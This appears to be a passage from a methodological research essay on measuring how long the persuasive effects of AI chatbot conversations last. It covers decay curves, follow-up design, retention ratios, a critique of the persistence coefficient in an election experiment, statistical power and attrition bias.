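If 40% of an effect remains after one month, exponential decay predicts that 0.4<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.01%, remains after ten months. A power law of the form (1 + *t*)<sup>−*b*</sup> predicts that more remains, but the amount depends on the unit of time. With *t* in months, 2<sup>−*b*</sup> = 0.4 gives a *b* of 1.32, and the prediction for ten months is 11<sup>−1.32</sup>, or about 4%. With *t* in days, 31<sup>−*b*</sup> = 0.4 gives a *b* of 0.27, and the prediction is 301<sup>−0.27</sup>, or about 22%.

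The table shows these curves at several delays, counting a month as 30 days. The last row shows a curve with a 14% floor, chosen to match the later result.

| Share of the effect remaining | Day 3 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 90 | Day 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 91% | 81% | 40% | 6% | 0.01% |
| Power law, time in months | 88% | 76% | 40% | 16% | 4% |
| Power law, time in days | 69% | 57% | 40% | 30% | 22% |
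| Exponential to a floor of 14% | 90% | 79% | 40% | 16% | 14% |

In the 2026 follow-up, the effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 3.3). Dividing the ends of that interval by 12.9 gives a range of roughly 3% to 26% for the share of the immediate effect that remained. The true range is a little wider because this calculation ignores uncertainty in the immediate effect.

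The exponential prediction lies far outside the range. Some participants answered after only five months, but even then the exponential curve predicts that just 1% of the effect would remain. A more serious concern is that the two studies differ, and the effects of the 2026 conversations may have faded more slowly from the start. But for even 3% of the effect to remain at ten months under exponential decay, about 70% would have to survive the first month, compared with the 36% to 42% measured in 2025. Unless the two studies differ that much, the results rule out simple exponential decay to zero.

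The other curves all remain possible, because both power laws fall within the range, as does any floor between 3% and 26%. But after five years, an effect with a floor of 14% would still be at 14%, while one that followed the power law in months would have dropped below 1%.

### How many follow-ups a curve needs

Any of these curves can fit the result of a single follow-up. If 40% of the effect remains at one month, the floor could be anywhere from zero to 40%. A floor of zero would mean the effect halves every 23 days, while a floor of 30% would mean the part above the floor halves every 11 days. The share left at ten months could therefore be anywhere from 0.01% to 40%.

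The immediate outcome doesn't help, because every curve starts at 1 by definition. Each unknown quantity in the formula therefore needs a follow-up of its own, and checking whether the curve fits takes at least one more:

| Curve | Unknown quantities | Follow-ups to fit it | Follow-ups to fit and check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | *k* | 1 | 2 |
| Power law, time scale fixed in advance | *b* | 1 | 2 |
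| Power law, time scale estimated | *b*, τ | 2 | 3 |
| Exponential to a floor | *c*, *k* | 2 | 3 |

These are minimums for results without any error. Real estimates are noisy, so four or five delays are safer.

Even with enough follow-ups, a study can't reliably tell a lasting effect from one that fades completely if all of them are early. Suppose 70% of an effect remains after 10 days and 55% after 20. The effect lost 30 percentage points in the first ten days and 15 in the next ten, so the fading part is halving every ten days. At that rate it will lose another 15 percentage points and level off at 40%. Now suppose the second result had been 49% instead of 55%. Then 70% of the effect survives each ten-day period, which is plain exponential decay with no floor. If the immediate effect was 10 points on the belief scale, the two cases differ by only 0.6 points at day 20, which few experiments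 could measure reliably. By day 100, 40% of the effect would remain in the first case and 3% in the second, a difference of almost 4 points on the scale.

Late follow-ups, by contrast, can miss how quickly an effect decayed. If the effect has already settled at its floor by day 60, measurements at days 60, 120 and 300 will all give the same result. In the table of predictions above, the power law in days is clearly different from the other curves within the first week. The power law in months and the curve with a floor are both at 16% at day 90, and only the measurement at day 300 separates them.

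Effects tend to fade more slowly as time passes, so it makes sense to space later follow-ups further apart. Delays of about 3, 10, 30, 100 and 300 days, each roughly three times the one before, would cover both the steep and the flat part of most plausible decay curves.

### Assigning delays at random

The cleanest way to compare delays is to assign them at random. Researchers randomly assign participants to the persuasive conversation or the active control, then randomly assign people within each group to be invited back after 3, 10, 30, 100 or 300 days. At each delay, they calculate the retention ratio. Because the delays are assigned at random, a lower ratio at 100 days than at 10 reflects the passing of time, provided that similar people reply at both delays.

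If participants are not randomly assigned to follow-up delays, differences between delays can reflect something other than time. People who answer an invitation the same day may differ in personality from those who need three reminders, so comparing them by how long they took would mix those differences with decay. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues invited everyone back in September 2026, so participants with a five-month delay had taken part in a later experiment than those with a ten-month delay. Comparing the two groups would not isolate the effect of time.

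The control group needs to answer at the same delays, because a control group that answered only at day 10 wouldn't show how far opinion had drifted by day 100. Even a matching control group can't remove every effect of outside events. If a scandal in the third month makes the AI's arguments look foolish, it will weaken the effect for everyone who answers afterward, and the curve will seem to drop at day 100. Spreading the conversations over several months helps, because the same event then falls at different delays for different people.

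The alternative is to ask everyone at every delay, as Coppock and colleagues did. This gives several follow-up answers per person instead of one, so the same number of participants yields a more precise curve. But each survey may remind people of the message and change their later answers, and more participants are missing by the end. Some designs could combine the two approaches, for instance by giving some participants one early and one late follow-up and surveying a separate group only at the end.

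Groups measured late should be larger than those measured early, because fewer people return and the remaining effect is smaller. The 2026 follow-up had 2,782 people and a confidence interval 2.9 points wide. If the immediate effect is 12.9 points, the power law in months and the curve with a 14% floor differ by only 1.3 points at day 300. Narrowing the interval to 1.3 points would take about five times as many people.

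Many teams can afford only one follow-up. In *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*, Alexander Coppock quotes Gaines, Kuklinski and Quirk's argument that the periods relevant to politics are "weeks, or months, not minutes". Researchers should time a single follow-up to match the decision they care about. If the concern is a chatbot that persuades voters six weeks before an election, they should measure the effect at six weeks and report the share that remains. They should not convert that share into a half-life, because that would assume a decay curve they haven't tested.

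## Estimating how much of an effect remains

The accuracy of a decay curve depends on the estimates used to draw it. Researchers have made these estimates in three ways: comparing the groups' average beliefs at follow-up, dividing that difference by the difference measured immediately after the conversation, and testing whether the people who changed most at first still show the most change later. The first two methods compare randomly assigned groups. The third compares individuals without relying on random assignment, and it can make persuasion seem to last when nobody was persuaded.

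One of the best-known findings about AI persuasion is that about a third of its effect on American voters lasted more than a month. This finding comes from comparing individuals.

### The American election experiment

In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) recruited 2,306 Americans in August and September 2024. Participants rated their preference between Kamala Harris and Donald Trump from 0 (Harris) to 100 (Trump), and said how likely they were to vote and whom they would choose if the election were held that day. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with an AI randomly assigned to argue for Harris or Trump, which took about eight minutes. The conversation was about either the policy issue or the personal quality that the participant considered most important. Afterwards, participants answered the same questions again.

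No participants talked to a neutral chatbot, so the persuasive effect is the difference between people who heard the case for Trump and people who heard the case for Harris. That difference was 2.9 points right after the conversation (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.7).

The researchers found much larger effects elsewhere, about 10 points in similar experiments before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and 23 points on a Massachusetts proposal to legalise psychedelics, among people without extreme views on it. In Canada and Poland, telling the AI to avoid facts and evidence cut the effect by more than half. The researchers suggest the American effect may have been small because people had already heard so much about Trump, and to a lesser extent Harris. Another possible reason is that the AI gave mixed messages by also trying to discourage the other candidate's supporters from voting.

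An effect of 2.9 points leaves little to measure once it begins to fade. According to the paper's published peer review file, *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues*, 1,936 participants (84%) answered the follow-up survey in October and early November, on average 41 days after their conversation.

### Comparing the groups at follow-up

The most direct estimate is *E*<sub>2</sub>, the persuasive effect at follow-up. Researchers usually calculate it with a regression that includes the baseline:

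$$t_2 = a + E_2\,G + c\,t_0 + \text{error}$$

Here *G* is 1 for people who had the persuasive conversation and 0 for the control group. Because of random assignment, adding *t*<sub>0</sub> doesn't change what *E*<sub>2</sub> measures, but it makes the estimate more precise by accounting for how people differed before the conversation.

When Lin and colleagues compared their two groups in this way, the remaining effect on candidate preference was 26% of the original, or about 0.75 points if the original is taken to be the full sample's 2.9 points. This remaining effect was not statistically distinguishable from zero (p > 0.1). With a p-value that high, the 95% confidence interval must span at least about −5% to 57% of the original effect. The comparison is therefore compatible with both complete decay and more than half of the effect lasting.

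The results for voting likelihood were similar: 42% of the original effect among Harris supporters and 36% among Trump supporters, neither of them significant.

One comparison was significant. At follow-up, people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI were 2.97 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for Harris than people who had talked to the pro-Trump AI (0.44 to 5.50). But the two groups differed by only 0.04 points in how likely they were to say they would vote for Trump. The researchers had not planned either test in advance, and after they corrected for the number of tests, the Harris result was right at the threshold for significance.

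### Dividing by the immediate effect

The retention ratio, *R*, is *E*<sub>2</sub> divided by *E*<sub>1</sub>, the immediate effect among the people who returned. It makes it possible to compare experiments with very different immediate effects, but it's easy to report it as if it were exact. Both effects are estimates, and the uncertainty in each carries over:

$$SE(R) \approx \frac{1}{E_1}\sqrt{SE_2^2 + R^2\,SE_1^2 - 2R\,C}$$

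*SE*<sub>1</sub> and *SE*<sub>2</sub> are the standard errors of the two effects (their typical sampling error), and *C* is their covariance, which measures how much their sampling errors vary together. The covariance is usually positive because both effects are measured in the same people. Suppose an effect falls from 10 points to 3, with standard errors of 1 and 1.5 and a covariance of 0.75. The retention ratio is 0.3, its standard error is 0.14, and the 95% interval runs from 0.03 to 0.57.

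Researchers can get an interval without the formula by bootstrapping. They draw a new sample at random from the people who returned, allowing repeats and keeping each person's ratings together, then recalculate both effects and the ratio. After several thousand draws, the middle 95% of the ratios gives the interval. Neither method works well if the immediate effect could plausibly be zero, because dividing by a number close to zero can produce almost any ratio.

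A retention ratio close to 1 can still be very uncertain. *General Intellectual Humility Is Malleable Through AI-Mediated Reflective Dialogue* (2026) tested whether talking to an AI could make people more willing to accept that they might be wrong. Two weeks later, the retention ratio was 1.02, with no detectable decay in a sample of 400. But the immediate effect was only 0.19 points, and the 95% interval for the difference between the immediate and later effects was about ±0.09 points. The true retention could have been from about 51% to 149%, so the effect may have halved.

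Comparing two retention ratios is even harder. The 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues don't show that the AI's effects fade more slowly than those of human persuaders. The AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, a retention of 15%, while the humans' effect fell from 7.3 to 0.4, a retention of 5%. However, the interval for the humans' later effect (−1.1 to 1.9 points) is compatible with a retention of anything from −15% to 26%, and the AI's could be as low as 3%. The AI was clearly more persuasive at follow-up, by 1.5 points (0.5 to 2.4), but its initial effect was also much larger.

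### Following individuals instead of groups

Lin and colleagues based their main result on a different calculation, the persistence coefficient. They asked whether people whose preference had changed more by the end of the conversation also showed more change a month later:

$$t_2 - t_0 = a + b\,(t_1 - t_0) + c\,t_0 + \text{error}$$

The persistence coefficient, *b*, is 1 if people keep all of their initial change and 0 if the change disappears. The researchers preregistered the analysis but added the baseline control afterward. For candidate preference, *b* was 0.34 (0.23 to 0.44), and they conclude that slightly more than a third of the original effects persisted. When they assumed complete decay among people who did not return, *b* was 0.25.

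This approach measures only the persistence of the initial change, whereas a difference between groups at follow-up could also come from a sleeper effect, a delayed change in people who had not changed at first. It also has more statistical power, the chance of detecting an effect that exists. The researchers simulated experiments with 400 combinations of sample size, initial effect, persistence and variation between people. The group comparison at follow-up was significant in 41% of them, and the persistence coefficient in 85%.

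The coefficient is more precise because it uses all the differences between individuals, most of which are unrelated to random assignment. The published regression results imply that, among people with the same baseline, the AI they talked to explains only about 2% of the variation in their immediate ratings. The other 98% includes differences in how people responded to the same AI, along with moods, accidental slider movements and anything else that made someone answer differently eight minutes later.

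The researchers also fitted a mediation model, which splits the effect at follow-up into a part that runs through the immediate outcome and a part that does not:

$$t_1 = i_1 + \alpha\,G + c_1 t_0 + \text{error}$$

$$t_2 = i_2 + b\,t_1 + d\,G + c_2 t_0 + \text{error}$$

The conversation changes the immediate rating by *α* points, and each point of that change is associated with a change of *b* points at follow-up. The full effect at follow-up is the sum of the indirect effect, *α* × *b*, and the direct effect, *d*. For candidate preference, the indirect effect was 0.82 points (0.44 to 1.38).

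Set beside the group comparisons, these results look odd:

| Outcome | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Persistence coefficient | Indirect effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preference (0 to 100) | 2.9 | about 0.75, not significant | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Would vote for Harris (points) | 3.1 | 2.97, significant | 0.50 | 1.23 |
| Would vote for Trump (points) | 2.2 | 0.04, not significant | 0.63 | 1.18 |

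The persistence coefficient was highest, at 0.63, for voting for Trump, the outcome with no visible effect left. The mediation model found a highly significant indirect effect of 1.18 points on this outcome, although the groups differed by only 0.04. The group comparisons are too imprecise to establish that the effect on voting for Trump disappeared while the effect on voting for Harris lasted, but if it did disappear, the persistence coefficient would not have shown it.

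### The coefficient when nobody is persuaded

Suppose nobody's belief changes, whether because of the AI or for any other reason. Each rating is the person's true belief plus some random error, perhaps from moving the slider carelessly. Take someone whose true belief is 60 and who gives a rating before the conversation, right after it, and at follow-up. If they answer 54 by mistake the first time and 60 the other two times, they seem to have changed by 6 points and kept the whole change. If they answer 60, then 66 by mistake, then 60, they seem to have changed by 6 points and lost the whole change by follow-up.

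When errors at baseline are as large and common as errors right after the conversation, these cases average out, and half of the change appears to last even though no belief has moved. A regression of the later change on the earlier one, without the baseline as a control, gives a coefficient of 0.5.

Adding the baseline barely helps. Let *r* be the reliability of the ratings, the share of their variance that reflects real differences between people. If reliability is the same each time and the errors are independent, any two of the three ratings have a correlation of *r*. Moving *t*<sub>0</sub> to the right-hand side of the persistence regression gives

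$$t_2 = a + b\,t_1 + (1 - b + c)\,t_0 + \text{error}$$

So *b* is simply the slope of the follow-up rating on the immediate rating, with the baseline held constant. For three ratings with equal variances, the standard formula for that slope is

$$b = \frac{r_{12} - r_{02}\,r_{01}}{1 - r_{01}^2}$$

where *r*<sub>12</sub> is the correlation between *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub>, and so on. All three correlations equal *r*, which leaves

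$$b = \frac{r - r^2}{1 - r^2} = \frac{r(1-r)}{(1-r)(1+r)} = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

Although the AI had no effect, the persistence coefficient is 0.47 when reliability is 0.9. With a large enough sample, this coefficient would be highly significant, and a researcher would report that almost half of the AI's effect had lasted.

Better measurement doesn't solve the problem, because the coefficient moves closer to a half as the ratings become more reliable, from 0.44 at a reliability of 0.8 to 0.49 at 0.97. Smaller errors produce smaller changes between ratings, but those changes still consist entirely of error. The immediate rating predicts the follow-up rating because it is a second reading of the same belief, and two readings predict the follow-up better than one does.

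The mediation model has the same problem. Suppose a conversation raises everyone's immediate rating by 10 points and the effect then disappears completely. With a reliability of 0.9, *b* is still 0.47, so the indirect effect is 4.7 points. The direct effect is −4.7 points, so the total effect is correctly zero. A researcher who reports only the indirect effect will describe 4.7 points of lasting persuasion even though the groups' averages at follow-up are identical.

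#### Why the simulations missed it

In simulations by Lin and colleagues, the coefficient on average matched the true share of the effect that lasted, for every combination they tried. But they generated each person's immediate rating as the baseline rating plus that person's response to the conversation, with no measurement error in either rating, so every change between the two was a real effect of the conversation. They added random noise only to the follow-up rating, where it makes the coefficient less precise but doesn't bias it.

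A more general formula covers both their simulations and the case in which nobody is persuaded. Let *v* be the variance of people's real responses to the conversation, *e* the variance of the error in each rating, and *β* the share of the real responses that lasts. When ratings are highly reliable, the coefficient is approximately

$$b \approx \frac{\beta v + e}{v + 2e}$$

This reduces to *β* when there is no error, as in the simulations, and to one half when there are no real responses. Between these extremes, error pulls the coefficient towards one half, whatever the true share.

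Since 0.34 is below a half, error of this kind can only have inflated it. If the error variance in each rating were a quarter of the variance in real responses, a coefficient of 0.34 would mean a true share of 0.26, the same as in the group comparison. If the two variances were equal, the true share would be only 0.02. In the American experiment, they would be equal if the errors had a standard deviation of about 6 points on the 100-point scale. These calculations are only a rough guide, because many participants had given ratings of 0 or 100, where errors can go in only one direction, but they show that a coefficient of 0.34 could result from substantial persistence or almost none.

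When the researchers left out the baseline, the coefficients for voting likelihood rose from 0.39 to 0.55 among Harris supporters and from 0.44 to 0.56 among Trump supporters. Those are close to the 0.5 that measurement error alone would produce. (For candidate preference, the supplement gives 0.72, but with the same confidence interval as one of the mediation results, so it is probably a copying error.)

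#### The defence against confounding

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that their persistence analyses are correlational and could be confounded. They consider confounding very unlikely because a confounder would have to change a person's ratings at *t*<sub>1</sub> and *t*<sub>2</sub> in the same way without affecting the rating at *t*<sub>0</sub>, and only about eight minutes separated *t*<sub>0</sub> and *t*<sub>1</sub>.

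Measurement error can cause confounding without any such event. If someone misplaces the slider at baseline but answers accurately afterwards, their later ratings will agree with each other and differ from the first. The confounder is the person's true belief, which affects all three ratings, and controlling for an imperfect measure of it removes only part of its influence. This is true whether the ratings are eight minutes or eight seconds apart.

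They also compare their method to a surrogate index, which uses early outcomes to predict a treatment's long-term effect. The index works only if changes caused by the treatment last as well as other changes of the same size. If one person moves the slider to be polite to the chatbot and another moves it to correct a mistaken first answer, there is no reason to expect both changes to last equally well.

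Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, are more cautious about the same estimator. They used it in a follow-up that found no significant difference between randomised groups on one of two outcomes. They say that the coefficient is not a causal effect and that they treat the results as "merely suggestive". The coefficient did not differ significantly between people who had the debunking conversation and people in the control groups. They expected this, reasoning that belief changes should persist to some extent whatever caused them. The same result would also be expected if the coefficient mostly reflected error in the ratings.

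That comparison is a useful check because the coefficient in a control group shows what ordinary variation produces without persuasion. The American election experiment had no control group.

#### How the result was received

None of the referees of *Persuading Voters using Human-AI Dialogues* questioned the coefficient. In a signed review, Alessandro Nai and Chiara Vargiu wrote that parts of the code, including the simulations, were too advanced for them to feel comfortable evaluating fully, and suggested that a statistical expert look at them. The authors replied that they had updated the repository to make the results easier to replicate.

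Another referee wanted corrections for post hoc comparisons before anyone interpreted the size of the effects, including the third that seemed to last. The authors answered that they had preregistered all the main analyses and that such corrections change p-values, not the size of an estimate. Both points are right, but neither addresses measurement error. Preregistration keeps researchers from choosing an analysis for its result, but a preregistered correlation between individuals' ratings still doesn't show that the conversation had an effect.

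Vargiu and Nai (2025) reported in *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary published in *Nature* alongside the paper, that "roughly one-third of the effect persisted" after a month, but did not mention how the researchers had arrived at the figure. Hackenburg and colleagues found a similar 36% to 42% after a month in their 2025 experiments, but theirs is a retention ratio based on randomised groups, so the two results do not independently confirm the same quantity.

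Instrumental-variable estimation is a standard way to isolate the part of people's immediate change that the conversation caused. It uses random assignment to do this, then measures how much change at follow-up goes with that part. With one persuasion group and one control group, the result is the retention ratio, *E*<sub>2</sub> divided by *E*<sub>1</sub>. A persistence coefficient that depends only on random assignment is therefore the same as the group comparison, and has the same wider confidence interval.

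### How many people a follow-up needs

The group comparison has low power because the remaining effect is small, and the remedy is a larger sample. For an 80% chance of detecting an effect at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{2(1-q^2)\,s^2\,(2.8)^2}{d^2}$$

Here *d* is the effect, *s* is the standard deviation of the ratings, and *q* is the correlation between the baseline and the outcome. The term 1 − *q*² is the share of the variance that the baseline doesn't explain. The 2.8 is the sum of 1.96 and 0.84. An estimate has to be 1.96 standard errors from zero to be significant, and the true effect has to be another 0.84 standard errors beyond that for 80% of experiments to reach significance.

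The table assumes a standard deviation of 25 points and an immediate effect of 10:

| What researchers want to detect | Effect (*d*) | Correlation with baseline (*q*) | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| The immediate effect | 10 | 0.9 | 19 |
| A third of it, after a delay | 3.3 | 0.7 | 460 |
| 14% of it, after a delay | 1.4 | 0.7 | 2,550 |

A follow-up designed to detect a third of the immediate effect needs about 24 times as many people as the immediate test. Most of the increase comes from the smaller effect. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of *d*, so an effect a third as large needs about nine times as many people. The sample must grow by another factor of 2.7 because people's ratings a month apart are less strongly correlated than ratings a few minutes apart, so the baseline accounts for less of the variation at follow-up.

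These sample sizes are the numbers of people who must return for the follow-up. If 84% return, as in the American election experiment, researchers need to start with about 550 people per group to end up with 460.

A sample of 460 people per group is enough to detect that some of the effect remains, but not to measure how much. The 95% interval around a 3.3-point effect would run from about 1 point to 5.6, or 10% to 56% of the initial effect. Estimating the percentage retained to within 10 percentage points either side would take around 2,450 people per group.

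The election experiment was much too small. Ratings on the Harris–Trump scale had a standard deviation of about 42 points, since most people strongly preferred one candidate. If the correlation between baseline and follow-up was 0.95, detecting a remaining effect of 0.75 points would have taken about 4,800 people in each group. The follow-up had roughly 970. Lin and colleagues warn that, in many of their simulations, relying on the group comparison would lead researchers to conclude wrongly that nothing had persisted. A non-significant result doesn't justify that conclusion, so researchers with a follow-up of this size can report the effect with its confidence interval and leave open whether any of it lasted.

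Researchers can also reduce the number of people they need. Asking several questions about the same belief and averaging the answers cancels out some of the error in each, which strengthens the correlation with baseline. If that raised *q* from 0.7 to 0.8, the sample needed to detect a third of the effect would fall from 460 to about 320 per group, provided the standard deviation stayed the same. Choosing an issue on which the AI has a larger immediate effect can reduce the sample much more. If the effect were 20 points instead of 10 and the same third remained, the sample would fall from 460 to about 115 per group, but the result may not apply to issues on which people are harder to persuade.

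## Participants who do not come back

When participants drop out, a study loses precision, which researchers can offset by recruiting more people at the start. But a larger sample does not correct bias. If people who felt persuaded are more likely to answer the second invitation, the study will overstate how well the effect lasted.

Costello, Rabb and colleagues ran two follow-ups to experiments that began within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. People who believed a conspiracy theory about the event either discussed it with an AI instructed to debunk it, chatted with an AI about whether cats or dogs make better companions, or read a list of known facts. For the follow-ups, the researchers combined the last two groups into one control group.

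Neither follow-up included a question about the theory people had discussed. Two months after the Trump experiment, the researchers asked about a second attempt on his life, which had just happened. One month after the Kirk experiment, they asked about a mass shooting at a church in Michigan and about general conspiracy beliefs, such as the belief that small secret groups control world politics. The follow-ups therefore tested whether debunking one theory made people less receptive to others. They can't show how much of the original belief change lasted, so they don't provide a retention ratio.

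### Quitting the conversation and missing the follow-up

Some participants quit during the first session. Others finish it but don't answer the later invitation.

Quitting during the session is more worrying, because the conversation may be the cause. In the Trump experiment, 32 people in the debunking group quit before the end, compared with 3 in the cats-or-dogs group and none in the fact-list group. The debunking group was twice as large as each of the others, but that explains only a little of the gap. In the Kirk experiment, the numbers were 28, 12 and 3, in the same order.

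Dropout during the session varies a lot between studies. In the 2026 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, 3.5% to 5% of people who started a conversation gave no final answer. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), which used spoken conversations, 19.3% of 870 participants left before giving one, and the researchers mostly blame technical difficulties.

People who quit early leave no immediate rating and may not answer the follow-up either. In the Trump experiment, 27 believers quit before the second rating, and none of them answered the follow-up. People who finish the session but don't return have given both a baseline and an immediate rating, so researchers know how much their belief changed during the session.

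Researchers should report return rates as a share of everyone assigned to a group. If 90% finish the conversation and 80% of those return, the follow-up covers 72% of the group. Reporting 80% would leave out people the conversation may have driven away. For *A Practical Guide to Dealing with Attrition in Political Science Experiments*, Lo, Renshon and Bassan-Nygate (2023) checked all 131 experimental articles in the field's specialist journal from 2014 to 2021 and found that 60% did not mention missing participants.

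### Why equal return rates are not enough

Researchers can look for bias by comparing return rates between groups. Ghanem, Hirshleifer and Ortiz-Becerra (2022), in *Testing Attrition Bias in Field Experiments*, reviewed 96 field experiments in economics and found this was the most common check, reported for 79% of them. But equal return rates don't make the groups comparable, because different kinds of people may have left each one.

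Suppose that out of every 100 people, 60 will return whichever conversation they have, 10 will return only after the persuasive conversation, 10 will return only after the unrelated one, and 20 will never return. Then 70% of both the treated and control groups return. Suppose also that the persuasive conversation changes nobody's mind. The 10 who return only after the persuasive conversation already agreed with the AI and enjoyed hearing it, and their average belief score is 70. The 10 who return only after the unrelated conversation disagree with the AI and would have found the persuasive one annoying, and their average is 30. The 60 who always return average 50. At follow-up, the treated returners average 53 and the control returners 47, so the study finds a lasting effect of almost 6 points when the true effect is zero.

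Unequal dropout rates can be harmless. If the chat window crashes at random in the treated group, fewer of its members will return, but those who do will still be typical of the group.

*The AI's Poker Face* reports no significant difference in dropout between its groups (p = 0.064) and takes this as a sign that dropout was not systematic. A p-value that close to the threshold is weak evidence that the rates were equal, and even equal rates would not show that similar people left each group.

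Ghanem and colleagues recommend checking the baseline ratings instead. These should be similar between the treated and control groups, both among people who returned and among people who didn't. In the invented example, this check would reveal the problem, because the 6-point gap existed before the conversations began. It can still miss differences in how people with similar baseline ratings reacted to the conversation. Persuasion studies can look for those differences as well, because they have a rating from immediately after the conversation for nearly everyone.

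Costello and colleagues made this comparison. The table shows how far the debunking conversation immediately lowered people's belief in their own theory, compared with the control group:

| Experiment | People who later returned | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 9.1 points | 4.6 points |
| Kirk | 7.5 points | 6.4 points |

In the Trump experiment, almost the same share of believers returned in the debunking group (58.7%) as in the control group (58.1%). But the immediate effect was about twice as large among people who came back. The 4.5-point difference could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.4 to 10.4), but the interval is also wide enough to include a great deal of selection.

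### The effect among returners and the effect among everyone

Even when the treated and control participants who return are comparable, their results may not apply to those who don't. Ghanem and colleagues illustrate this with Progresa, a Mexican programme that paid poor families whose children attended school. About 87% of the children whom the later surveys reached had been enrolled in school at baseline, compared with 61% of those the surveys missed. Among both the reached and the missed children, the treated and control groups looked alike. The later comparison therefore gave a fair estimate of the programme's effect on the kind of child who could be found again, but not on all the children in the study.

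The same gap can appear in a persuasion study. Suppose 70% of people return and the effect among them is 4 points. If the effect among the other 30% is zero, the effect among everyone is 2.8 points. If it is also 4 points, the overall effect is 4, and if it is 8 points, the overall effect is 5.2. A developer deciding whether a model is safe to release needs the overall effect, because the model's users will include people who ignore survey invitations. Researchers can estimate this effect or bound the error in several ways, but each relies on an assumption they can't fully test.

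### Weighting the people who return

Inverse-probability weighting counts some returners more heavily so that they stand in for similar people who are missing. Researchers use what they know about participants to estimate each person's chance of returning, then weight each returner by one divided by that chance. A returner who had an 80% chance counts as 1.25 people, and one who had a 50% chance counts as 2.

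A treated group might contain 100 people who changed their rating a lot during the session and 100 who hardly changed it. Of those who changed a lot, 90 return, with an average belief of 58. Of those who hardly changed, 60 return, with an average of 50. The plain average is 54.8 because people who changed a lot are overrepresented among those who return. Weighting the two types equally, as in the original group, gives 54.

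The method assumes that, among people with the same measured characteristics, returning is unrelated to belief at follow-up. This assumption fails if something that happens after the session affects both. For example, someone who later discovers that the AI misled them may drop the belief and also ignore the researchers' messages, and nothing recorded on the day of the session would predict it. Each type of person must also have some chance of returning, because otherwise there may be no similar participants to represent those who are missing.

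In its simplest form, weighting also assumes that the conversation doesn't affect anyone's chance of returning. *Correcting Attrition Bias using Changes-in-Changes* (2022) points out that this implies equal return rates across groups. Costello and colleagues avoided this assumption by estimating participants' chances of returning separately in the debunking and control groups. They used 13 characteristics, including four belief ratings from before the conversation and the same four from after it.

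After the Trump experiment, 448 of the 789 participants (56.8%) answered the later survey, including 270 who had started out believing a conspiracy theory about the July attempt. Among these believers, the odds of thinking that only a select few would ever know the truth about the second attempt were 0.52 times as high in the debunking group as in the control group. Weighting changed this ratio only slightly, to 0.55. For the belief that the truth would stay hidden from most people, the ratio went from 0.48 to 0.49, and both results remained significant. Weighting could not account for the 27 believers who had quit early, since none of them returned.

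After the Kirk experiment, 872 of 1,042 believers (84%) returned, but the results were less stable:

| Effect on beliefs one month later | Unweighted | Weighted |
|---|---|---|
| General conspiracy beliefs | −3.33 (−6.57 to −0.09) | −2.34 (−5.61 to 0.92) |
| Theories about the church shooting | −0.46 (−3.30 to 2.37) | −0.03 (−2.87 to 2.81) |

The immediate ratings may explain why the effect on general conspiracy beliefs shrank. When asked whether there had been a cover-up, treated people who later returned gave ratings 3.1 points lower than treated people who didn't, after accounting for their baseline. In the control group, returners gave ratings 2.0 points higher than non-returners. The debunking therefore looked more effective among returners than it had been in the full sample, and weighting removed part of that exaggeration.

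Thirty percent of the estimate depended on who came back, even with a return rate of 84%. That should worry researchers more than the loss of significance, because the unweighted interval only just excluded zero and the study had roughly a one in three chance of detecting a true effect of 2.5 points. The weighted result is compatible with no effect, but also with one larger than the original estimate.

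The weighted result also depends on which characteristics researchers use to calculate the weights. With only the eight belief ratings, the effect was −2.88 points. Choosing the characteristics before seeing the follow-up data keeps researchers from picking the ones that give the result they prefer.

### Lee bounds

Lee bounds give a range for the effect instead of a single corrected estimate. The economist David Lee developed them for a similar problem in *Training, Wages, and Sample Selection* (2008). He wanted to know whether Job Corps, an American training programme, raised wages, but only people with jobs have wages, and the programme affected who had a job.

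Suppose 80% of the treated group and 70% of the control group return. The method assumes that the conversation affects returning in one direction only (an assumption called monotonicity). Here, it may bring some people back, but it never puts anyone off. The control returners are then the people who would return in any case, 70 out of every 100. The 80 treated returners consist of the same kind of people plus 10 whom the conversation brought back. Those 10 make up 12.5% of the treated returners:

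$$\text{share to trim} = 1 - \frac{0.70}{0.80} = 0.125$$

Nobody knows which 10 they are, so researchers estimate the effect at both extremes. They remove the 12.5% of treated returners with the highest beliefs and compare the rest with the control group, which gives the lower bound. Then they put those people back, remove the 12.5% with the lowest beliefs, and compare again to get the upper bound.

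Suppose the 80 treated returners average 54 and the control returners average 51, a difference of 3 points. If the 10 highest treated ratings average 90, removing them lowers the treated average to 48.9. If the 10 lowest average 10, removing them raises it to 60.3. The effect then lies between −2.1 and 9.3 points, before allowing for sampling error. This range applies only to people who would return whichever group they were assigned to.

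That range is wide, but it would be much wider without the assumption. Worst-case bounds replace every missing rating with 0 or 100, first to make the effect as small as possible and then to make it as large as possible. With 20% of ratings missing in one group and 30% in the other, the range is 50 points wide.

Narrow Lee bounds can be misleading, because their width depends on the difference between the groups' return rates and not on how many people are missing. In the Job Corps study, Lee bounded the effect on wages at week 90 between 4.2% and 4.3%, although wages were missing for about 54% of people. When the return rates are equal, researchers trim nobody and the two bounds coincide. In the earlier example, where 70% of each group returned, both bounds would equal 6 points of persuasion, although no persuasion happened. The bounds fail there because the persuasive conversation brought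 some people back and discouraged others from returning, which breaks the one-direction assumption.

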